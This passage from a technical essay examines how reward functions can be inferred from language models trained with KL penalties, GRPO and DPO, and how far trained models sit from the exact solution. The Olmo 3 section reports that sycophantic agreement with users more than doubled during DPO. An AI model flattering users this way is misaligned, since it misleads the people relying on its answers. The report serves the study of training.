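$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla K] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

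The term with $\nabla K$ is the change in the estimate for a given answer. The other term arises because changing the parameters also changes which answers the model samples. If the code adds $K$ to the loss and differentiates it, it gets only the $\nabla K$ term. If it subtracts $K$ from the reward and treats it as a fixed score, it gets only the sampling term. (Doing both gives the correct gradient for either estimator.)

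For K1, the $\nabla K$ term is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla \log \pi]$, which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero. K1 in the loss therefore adds only noise and, on average, does not move the model towards the reference model, however large $\beta$ is set. K1 in the reward supplies the whole gradient and is the only one of the four combinations that is unbiased. Even this holds only if the model that generates the answers is the one being trained. In large asynchronous systems, the generating model lags behind the one being trained, so none of the four is exactly unbiased.

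K3 in the loss is the version that popular implementations of GRPO use. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group. For a single-step choice, the expected gradient works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla \text{K3}] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

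This is the forward KL divergence, which has the two models the other way round and averages over the reference model's answers. So the run is really maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to every $\pi(y)$ must be the same constant $\lambda$:

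$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(y) = \lambda - \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The reward now depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained ones 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The usual inversion gives reward gaps of 1 and 1. If the run had K3 in the loss, the same probabilities would imply gaps of about 1.77 between A and B and 0.65 between B and C. Conversely, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under a forward penalty lead to probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, and an auditor who took logarithms would report gaps of 0.55 and 1.34 instead of 1 and 1. Both formulas rise with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so using the wrong one preserves the order of the answers but changes the spacing between their rewards.

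For longer answers, K3 in the loss compares the two models at each token given the text so far, so it doesn't penalize a token for divergence that the token leads to later. If the model could adjust every token's probabilities freely, the run would settle where each token's advantage (how much more reward it leads to than the average choice at that point) equals $\beta(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$. Multiplying the token ratios gives the ratio for the whole answer, but this product has no simple relation to the answer's reward.

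Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because the objective then has no maximum. By the same algebra, its expected gradient for a single-step choice is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Subtracting this penalty rewards the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which grows without limit as the probability of any answer approaches zero. If training has halved an answer's probability, K1 gives that answer a bonus of $0.69\beta$, which helps raise its probability again, whereas K3 gives it a penalty of $0.31\beta$, which can lower its probability further.

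Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient of the penalty, for a single-step choice | Training of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | $\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the intended one | Stable, with the best accuracy of the four |
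| K1 in the loss | Zero | Llama unstable at three of four penalty weights; Qwen stable at 0.05 but unstable at 1 |
| K3 in the reward | $\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | Partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight |
| K3 in the loss | $\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | Stable, with lower accuracy than K1 in the reward |

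At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Where K1 in the loss was stable, the model performed much like one trained without a penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. In Qwen checkpoints, the forward divergence stayed lower with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward, which also fits the derivation for K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues don't think this explains the difference in accuracy, and they leave the cause open.

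Training with K3 in the loss is stable, which makes an auditor's job harder. A collapsed run is easy to notice, but a GRPO run with a forward KL penalty produces a good model to which the standard inversion doesn't apply.

### The penalty weight

Even with the intended penalty, the $\beta$ in the configuration file may not be the right one for the formula. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. This division changes the balance between reward and penalty exactly as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ would. With a checker that awards 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a prompt that the model gets right half the time and 0.3 on one that it gets right a tenth of the time. The effective penalty weight therefore differs between prompts and changes as the model improves, so reward gaps can't be compared across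 prompts as they could with a shared $\beta$.

Many developers now set $\beta$ to zero. With a 0-or-1 checker, the objective is then just the probability of a correct answer. All correct answers earn the same top reward, so a model that puts all its probability on correct answers is optimal, however it divides that probability among them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct answer, which is too strong. Even if a run had reached an optimum, the ratios among correct answers would depend on the path training took.

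### The number of steps

One training method does leave ratios of the right form without any penalty. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, where the ordinary gradient measures it by how much it changes the parameters. Take a one-step problem in which the model can adjust each answer's probability freely. An exact natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\, r(y)$ to every answer's log-probability and then rescales. After $T$ steps,

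$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(\eta T\, r(y))$$

This is the exact solution for a penalty weight of $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$, even though the objective contained no penalty. In the three-answer example, ten steps of size 0.1 give the same probabilities as $\beta = 1$, and twenty steps give the same probabilities as $\beta = 0.5$.

With a true KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and small steps, the same method gives log-probability ratios that match the exact solution for

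$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{1 - e^{-\beta \eta T}}$$

The effective weight is near $1/(\eta T)$ for a short run and approaches the nominal $\beta$ for a long one. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the effective weight is 0.25 when $\eta T = 5$ and almost exactly 0.1 when $\eta T = 50$. Stopping early would then be harmless for most purposes, because the auditor would get only the scale of the reward wrong.

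The ordinary policy gradient doesn't have this property. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only A and B are correct. The average reward is 0.7. An ordinary step changes each answer's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) by the step size times $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - 0.7)$. With a step size of 1, the changes are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Log-probability ratio after one natural step | Log-probability ratio after one ordinary step |
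|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.79 | −0.27 |

Answer B became less likely during training even though it earned full reward. Its logit rose, but the rescaling lowered its probability by more than that rise increased it. An auditor using the standard inversion would conclude that training had penalised B relative to A, although the checker gave both answers the same reward. The trained model cannot be an exact solution, because an exact solution never lowers the probability of an answer with the highest available reward.

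The factor $\pi(y)$ is to blame, because it gives common answers a bigger push than rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for ordinary gradient ascent with very small steps. Writing $a_i$ for the reward of answer $i$ minus the current average,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i\, a_i - \pi_j\, a_j$$

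Two correct answers have $a_i = a_j$, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. In the example, A starts 6 times as likely as B. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, A becomes about 33 times as likely as B, and the probability of B falls from 10% to about 3%.

Sinha and colleagues consider this collapse inevitable whenever training maximises expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm. The natural gradient is a counterexample for answers with equal rewards, because it leaves A exactly 6 times as likely as B at every step. Sinha and colleagues also say the ratio grows exponentially, but with a 0-or-1 checker the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as accuracy rises, so this growth slows. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) is more careful, finding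 that binary rewards don't themselves favour concentration and that the concentration comes from the way training updates the model.

Their experiments suggest that the effect is large in practice. They built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, where a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods in five domains, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, that number was as low as 22. When they also trained the model on one stored example of each solution it had found, accuracy and diversity improved. The checker was the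 same with and without this extra training, which supports their explanation, although the extra training adds a term to the loss.

If a model has almost stopped using one valid method of proof, that is weak evidence that its reward disfavoured the method. The method may just have been less common at the start of training.

A concentrated model isn't proof of a failed run either. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to $\beta$. This follows from the formula for the exact solution, in which a reward gap of $10\beta$ multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The formula leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged, so concentration among those does count against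 optimality. Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy on a mathematics competition eventually dropped sharply under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and they attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies.

Some proposed remedies would require yet another way of recovering the reward from the trained model. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in the sampled group. In their idealised analysis, the resulting model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. An auditor of such a run should therefore infer the reward from the trained model's probabilities, without using the reference model.

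Real runs use neither of the idealised gradients. A parameter update that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, the optimiser rescales updates, and each batch samples only a few answers. The number of training steps still matters, sometimes a lot. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise the base model's own log-probability, with no penalty. The best checkpoint scored 63.5% on a set of mathematics problems, and the last scored 19.6%. The stated objective was the same throughout, but rewards inferred from the two checkpoints would describe very different models.

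### Preference pairs with a single label

These worries also apply to DPO, even though its loss comes from the formula for the exact solution. If training minimised that loss, the implicit reward would be the one that best fits the preference data, but with the usual kind of data, the loss has no minimum.

Let $h$ be the log-probability ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the other. The loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows and approaches zero without ever reaching it. Whatever the current gap, a wider one scores better. If ten people had judged the pair and nine had chosen the same answer, the average loss would be

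$$-0.9 \log \sigma(\beta h) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

which is lowest at $\beta h = \log 9$, or about 2.2. The one dissenting vote keeps the gap finite. Preference datasets usually have a single label for each pair, so only conflict with other pairs could hold the gap back, and a large model can often satisfy all of them at once. The penalty weight doesn't help, because $\beta$ only sets the units in which $h$ grows.

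The size of a DPO model's implicit reward therefore depends on when training stopped. If gradient descent with a constant step size acts directly on $h$, starting from zero, the time needed to reach an implicit reward gap of $u = \beta h$ is proportional to $e^u + u - 1$. Going from a gap of 3 to a gap of 6 multiplies the total training time by about 18. The gap's growth slows so much that a run can appear to have converged when it hasn't.

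The loss also stays the same when both answers' log-probability ratios change by the same amount. If both ratios fall by 5, $h$ is unchanged, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the dataset. Such an answer can end up with a high implicit reward although no one compared it with anything. For the training pairs, the sign of the gap is meaningful, but it usually matches the label, which an auditor with access to the data would already know.

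### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough for others to carry out these checks. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models along with their data and code. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints available for the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces which checkpoint each stage started from.

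| Stage | Starting model | Training signal | Explicit KL penalty | How the stage ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised | Base | About 2.3 million example answers | None | Two epochs, then a merge of two checkpoints |
| Think, DPO | Think, supervised | 200,000 preference pairs | None; the DPO loss contains $\beta$ and the reference | One epoch, with the amount of data tuned on benchmarks |
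| Think, reinforcement learning | Think, DPO | Checkers and a judge model, about 105,000 prompts | None | For the 32-billion-parameter model, 750 steps, later extended to 2,300 |
| Instruct, supervised | Think, supervised | About 2.2 million example answers | None | Choice of checkpoint by benchmarks and manual tests |
| Instruct, DPO | Instruct, supervised | About 260,000 preference pairs | None; the DPO loss contains $\beta$ and the reference | Choice of checkpoint by benchmarks, answer length and manual tests |
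| Instruct, reinforcement learning | One of two DPO candidates | Checkers and a judge model, about 172,000 prompts | None | Choice of checkpoint by benchmarks, answer length and manual tests |
| RL-Zero | Base | Mainly checkers, by domain | None | Fixed run |

None of these stages meets the conditions for the exact solution, though they fail for different reasons.

The supervised stages have no reward to recover. Their log-probability ratios show how the example answers differ from what the starting model would have written. The developers made the final supervised Think checkpoint by averaging the parameters of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, so it isn't the end point of a training run.

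In the DPO stage, the preferences are mostly not human judgements. For each prompt, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. (The Instruct data adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged.) With unlimited data of this kind, both models would sometimes write the same answer, labels would conflict, and the loss would have a finite minimum. The fitted reward would then be

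$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{32B}}(y)}{p_{\text{0.6B}}(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

or how much likelier the large model is than the small one to write the answer. That is a useful description of what the stage pushes towards, and nobody would guess it from the word "preference". In reality a long answer almost never recurs, each pair points one way, and the gap has no natural limit. The developers found that performance on some benchmarks peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then got worse or stopped improving, so they treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune. In effect they chose the scale of the implicit reward by looking at benchmark scores.

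The value of $\beta$ also needs checking. *WildTrace* repeated the Instruct stages with $\beta = 5$ for DPO and 450 steps of reinforcement learning, but these settings can't be assumed to match the original run's. The meaning of $\beta$ also depends on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens. At $\beta = 5$, an implicit reward gap of 3 corresponds to 0.6 nats for the whole answer if the code sums them, but 0.6 nats per token, or 300 nats for a pair of 500-token answers, if it averages them.

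The reinforcement-learning stage uses a modified GRPO. The developers removed the KL term to allow larger changes to the model, and reported that this caused neither instability nor excessive optimisation of the reward. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which removes one source of variation between prompts. Clipping limits the incentive for large changes at each update, but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. If all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the code discards the group, so any change in the model's probabilities on a prompt it always gets right is a side effect of training on other prompts.

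The 32-billion-parameter run had not converged when the developers stopped it at 2,300 steps. They had run out of computing power, and performance was still improving. The score on one test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 at step 750 to 68.1 at step 2,300. With both checkpoints, one can check directly whether the run behaved like an exact natural gradient with a constant step size. If it did, every gap between the log-probability ratios of two answers to the same prompt would be about three times as wide at step 2,300 as at step 750. Gaps that grew by different factors, or changed sign, would show that the run hadn't followed that path.

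Using the right pair of checkpoints matters as much as any of this. The log-probability ratio between the final Think model and the base model is a sum over stages:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

where SFT stands for the supervised stage. Only the RL-to-DPO term relates to the checkers and the judge. An auditor who used the whole sum could easily blame the wrong stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter models agree with a user in a sycophantic way. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with the supervised one would suggest that the reward for reinforcement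 learning favoured flattery, when the change came from pairs of strong and weak answers. The Instruct line has a further trap. Its supervised stage began from a Think checkpoint, so a comparison with the base model includes reasoning training that the Instruct stages never used. And since the developers tried reinforcement learning from two different DPO candidates, an auditor should confirm that the released DPO checkpoint is the one that led to the final model.

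In RL-Zero, a single run separates the two checkpoints, so there are no intermediate stages to account for. The developers also ran this setup with random rewards of 0 or 1 as a control, to see whether training alone would bring out memorised benchmark answers. Benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. A random reward has the same average for every answer, so under a KL penalty the exact solution would be the base model, with a log-probability ratio of zero everywhere. Measuring the trained model's actual ratios would show how much apparent reward a training run can produce when the reward does not depend on the answer.

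## Measuring how far a trained model is from the solution

A training record can show that a run probably missed the exact solution, but not by how much. Measuring the distance requires the reward as well as both models, so an outside auditor who is still trying to infer the reward has to rely on what others have measured on comparable models.

### The shortfall in the objective

The derivation of the exact solution showed that any other model falls short of the best possible score by

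$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

As Korbak and colleagues put it, training with a KL penalty amounts to minimising this divergence.

The same quantity measures the error in the implicit reward. The implicit reward omits the constant for the prompt, so add the constant back to make it comparable with the true reward:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

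For the exact solution, $\hat r = r$. For any other model, subtracting $r(y)$ and using the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\hat r(y) - r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y) - r(y)\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The implicit reward is too high for answers that the model gives too often and too low for answers that it gives too rarely. These errors partly cancel when averaged over the model's own answers, but the average is never negative, because those answers include more of the ones the model gives too often.

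Suppose training stops at probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three-answer example, where $\beta = 1$ and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Exact solution | Trained model | Error in implicit reward | Contribution to the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.52 | +0.155 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | +0.03 | +0.008 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.28 | −0.112 |

The KL is 0.051 nats. The model scores 0.98 out of a possible 1.03, or 95%, which most developers would consider a success. But its implicit rewards for A and C are only 1.20 apart, when the true rewards are 2 apart. A model can therefore be nearly optimal by its own objective and still give an estimate of a reward gap that is 40% too small.

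A small KL limits how many of the model's answers can have badly overstated rewards. If the KL is $K$ nats, then for any $t$ above 1, at most a fraction $K/(t-1)$ of the model's answers have an implicit reward that is too high by more than $t\beta$. For example, at a KL of 1 nat, at most a quarter of the answers can have rewards that are too high by more than $5\beta$. This bound is of little use to an auditor interested in answers the model almost never gives.

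### Rare answers

Suppose the exact solution gives some harmful answer a probability of 0.000001, and the trained model gives it 0.001. This answer adds $0.001 \times \log 1000$, or 0.0069 nats, to the KL. The other answers have slightly too little probability, which subtracts 0.0010 nats, so the total is about 0.006. Nobody would notice a shortfall of that size in a training curve. Yet the implicit reward of the harmful answer is too high by $6.9\beta$, and an auditor would conclude that training punished the answer much less than it actually did.

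The KL rises even less when the model's probability is too low. If the answer should have probability 0.001 and the model gives it 0.000001, the KL rises by only 0.001 nats, but the implicit reward is too low by $6.9\beta$.

There is some evidence that training does leave errors among rare answers. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to sample it, which becomes less and less common as training succeeds. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with replies of at most two tokens. That is short enough to compute the total probability of replies containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods lowered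 this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that trains a second model to find low-reward replies, and then makes those replies less likely, lowered it much further. The average reward was nearly identical in all the runs, so it gave no sign of the difference. (These runs had no KL penalty. Further runs with one also favoured the new method.)

### Estimating the constant

To compute the KL, write it as

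$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] + \log Z$$

The expectation is easy to estimate by sampling answers from the trained model and scoring them. $Z$ is hard to estimate because it is a sum over every possible answer.

Comparing two checkpoints doesn't require $Z$. It is the same for every model with the same reward, reference model and penalty weight, so it cancels. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) relies on this to rank methods by their closeness to a shared target distribution. A developer could likewise establish that one checkpoint is 3 nats closer to the exact solution than another, without knowing whether the better one is 1 nat away or 50.

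With a checker that awards 0 or 1, $Z$ depends only on the reference model's success rate $p$:

$$Z = 1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and $\beta = 0.05$. Then $\log Z$ is 18.8. The exact solution is right almost every time and is 1.2 nats from the reference model. Suppose the trained model is right 90% of the time and is 5 nats from the reference model. Its distance from the exact solution is $5 - 0.9/0.05 + 18.8$, or 5.8 nats. To calculate this, a developer only needs to measure two success rates and an average log-probability ratio. These are easy to measure unless the reference model succeeds so rarely that its success rate is hard to estimate.

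Other rewards require a more general method. $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, so one can estimate it by sampling from that model. This estimate can be unreliable when $\beta$ is small, because a few answers with very high rewards supply most of the total and a sample may contain none of them. Importance sampling instead draws answers from another distribution $q$ and corrects for the difference by averaging the weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)/q(y)$. These weights vary less the closer $q$ is to the exact solution $\pi^*$, and they all equal $Z$ when $q = \pi^*$.

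The trained model is an obvious candidate for $q$, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) estimates $\log Z$ from a group of its answers in this way. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the same idea into a training loss. They define an adjusted reward for each answer:

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

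For the exact solution, $R$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Take a group of $m$ sampled answers and write $\bar R$ for their average adjusted reward. Their measure of how far $R$ is from constant is then equivalent to

$$\beta \log \frac{\sum_i \exp\big((R_i - \bar R)/\beta\big)}{m}$$

If the answers come from the trained model itself, this estimate approaches the true shortfall as the group grows, but for a finite group it is too low on average.

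The estimated shortfall can be far too low, because samples from the trained model can't show that it has stopped giving an answer it should give. Suppose the exact solution is equally likely to give a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction, while the trained model gives the proof by contradiction once in a million answers. The trained model's KL from the exact solution is 0.69 nats. But a group of eight answers will almost certainly all be the same proof with the same adjusted reward, so the estimated shortfall will be zero.

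The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the exact solution's answers instead, and in this example it is 6.2 nats. Measuring it requires samples from the exact solution, which are hard to get. One can draw $n$ answers from the reference model and pick one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The distribution of the picked answer approaches the exact solution as $n$ grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows why this is impractical for long answers. In its idealised model of text, selecting among whole blocks takes exponentially more samples than selecting one symbol at a time.

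### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) deals with long answers by selecting among them while they are incomplete. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many answers in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, it weights every partial answer, then copies some with high weights and drops some with low weights.

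The reward arrives only when an answer is complete, so the researchers train a "twist function", a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is. Ideally its output would be proportional to the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. They estimate $Z$ by averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages. A bad twist function makes this estimate noisy, but it is still right on average.

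The logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, so this procedure gives a lower bound on $\log Z$. For an upper bound, the researchers include one exact sample from $\pi^*$ among the answers and keep it through every round of copying and dropping. Both bounds tighten as the number of parallel answers grows. If the bounds are close, $\log Z$ is known accurately, and so are the divergences in both directions.

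Zhao and colleagues chose tasks for which exact samples were available. In the first, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with a toxic story. The reward was the log-probability that a classifier assigned to the story being toxic, with $\beta = 1$. Keeping each of the reference model's stories with the probability the classifier assigned gives exact samples from $\pi^*$. In the second task, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review. In the third, the story model had to fill in 15 tokens before a given 10-token continuation, with the continuation's log-probability as the reward. Exact samples for this task come directly from the reference model, because when it writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample for the last 10.

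The training methods compared include PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. The comparison also includes models that sample directly with the help of a twist function. Each table cell gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, in nats.

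| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 and 1.32 | 1.04 and 0.87 | 19.4 and 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 and 1.12 | 0.72 and 0.57 | 13.3 and 4.9 |
| Their own twist-learning method | 1.11 and 1.07 | 0.55 and 0.47 | 23.9 and 8.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO came closest to the solution when distance is measured in the direction that PPO minimises. Its implicit reward was too high by 0.98 on average, so a typical story from the model was about 2.7 times as likely as it should have been. On the infilling task, the average error was 19.4, so a typical answer was more than 100 million times as likely as it should have been.

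The infilling reward is unusually demanding, since most 15-token passages lead badly into a given continuation. But the task resembles ordinary fine-tuning, which uses thousands of prompts, in that one model had to handle a different continuation each time, and the figures are averages over 2,000 of them. The toxicity and review tasks each had a single prompt, so I would not take the 1-nat results as typical.

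### Larger models and preference training

These models were tiny by current standards. For a larger model, figures from Zhang and Zhang (2026) allow a rough lower bound on the distance from the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.01$. In one run they kept the reference model fixed, so the exact solution is well defined. That solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{100}$, so it would almost never fail on a problem that the base model solves even occasionally.

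The base model solved 62.7% of the problems in five benchmarks at least once in 32 attempts, so the exact solution would be right at least that often. The trained model was right 33.0% of the time. Its reward was about 0.30 too low per problem, and dividing by $\beta$ gives 30 nats. Even after a generous deduction for the penalty the exact solution would incur, the average KL is at least 25 nats.

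The benchmark problems were not in the training objective, so this figure reflects both incomplete training and incomplete generalisation. Both also affect the results of an auditor who applies the inversion formula to new prompts. The run also used Zhang and Zhang's own loss, which worked much better when they replaced the reference model every 160 updates. Accuracy then reached 46.6%, but each replacement also made the overall target more extreme.

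In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) measure DPO's shortfall exactly in synthetic problems, where they know the true reward behind the preference labels and can compute $\pi^*$. They prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, if there are enough labels and the pairs cover all the relevant differences between answers. The proof assumes that the model can represent the exact solution and that its parameters stay within fixed limits. These limits stop reward gaps from growing endlessly, which single labels otherwise allow.

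The choice of pairs also affects the shortfall. In one experiment with 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt, choosing pairs by the proposed criterion left a shortfall 58–61% smaller than an existing selection method did with the same number of labels. So two DPO models with the same loss and the same amount of data can differ by more than a factor of two in their distance from the solution.

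### Ranking preferred answers

All these measurements require the model's reward, which most developers don't release. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines a consequence of optimality that can be tested with only preference data in which several people judged each pair. The paper measures how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one, and compares this "ranking accuracy" with what the exact solution would achieve.

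Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The usual model of preferences sets $\alpha = \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, so the reward gap is $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Substituting this into the formula for the exact solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is above 1.

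Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, the reference model gives the preferred answer only 0.01 times the probability of the other, and $\beta = 0.1$. The raters' odds are $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$, and raising them to the power $1/\beta = 10$ gives about 4,780. The exact solution therefore makes the preferred answer $0.01 \times 4{,}780 \approx 47.8$ times as likely as the other, which ranks the pair correctly. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is only 69 and the ratio is 0.69, so even a perfectly trained model would rank the pair wrongly.

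Chen and colleagues computed both accuracies for four released models on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. They tried a range of penalty weights.

| Model | Measured accuracy | Ideal accuracy (lowest, median and highest over $\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90%, 99%, 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91%, 99%, 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67%, 93%, 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91%, 99%, 100% |

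All four did worse than a coin toss. Length is probably part of the reason, because people tend to prefer longer answers, and a longer answer's probability is usually lower because it is a product of more probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the measured accuracies to 53–54%, still well below the median ideal accuracies of 73–98%.

If the inputs to the formula are right, a gap of 57 points means the model is not the exact solution. But the inputs are doubtful, because AlpacaFarm's pairs and raters may differ from those used to train a model. A model could be exactly optimal for its own reward even if its preferences differ from those of AlpacaFarm's raters. The developers' $\beta$ may also lie outside the range tested, although the ideal accuracy stays well above the measured accuracy throughout that range.

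Small panels of raters are another problem. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, all four members of a panel will prefer it 41% of the time. The formula then treats the reward gap as infinite and counts the pair as one the exact solution must rank correctly, however low the preferred answer's probability under the reference model. This overstates the ideal accuracy.

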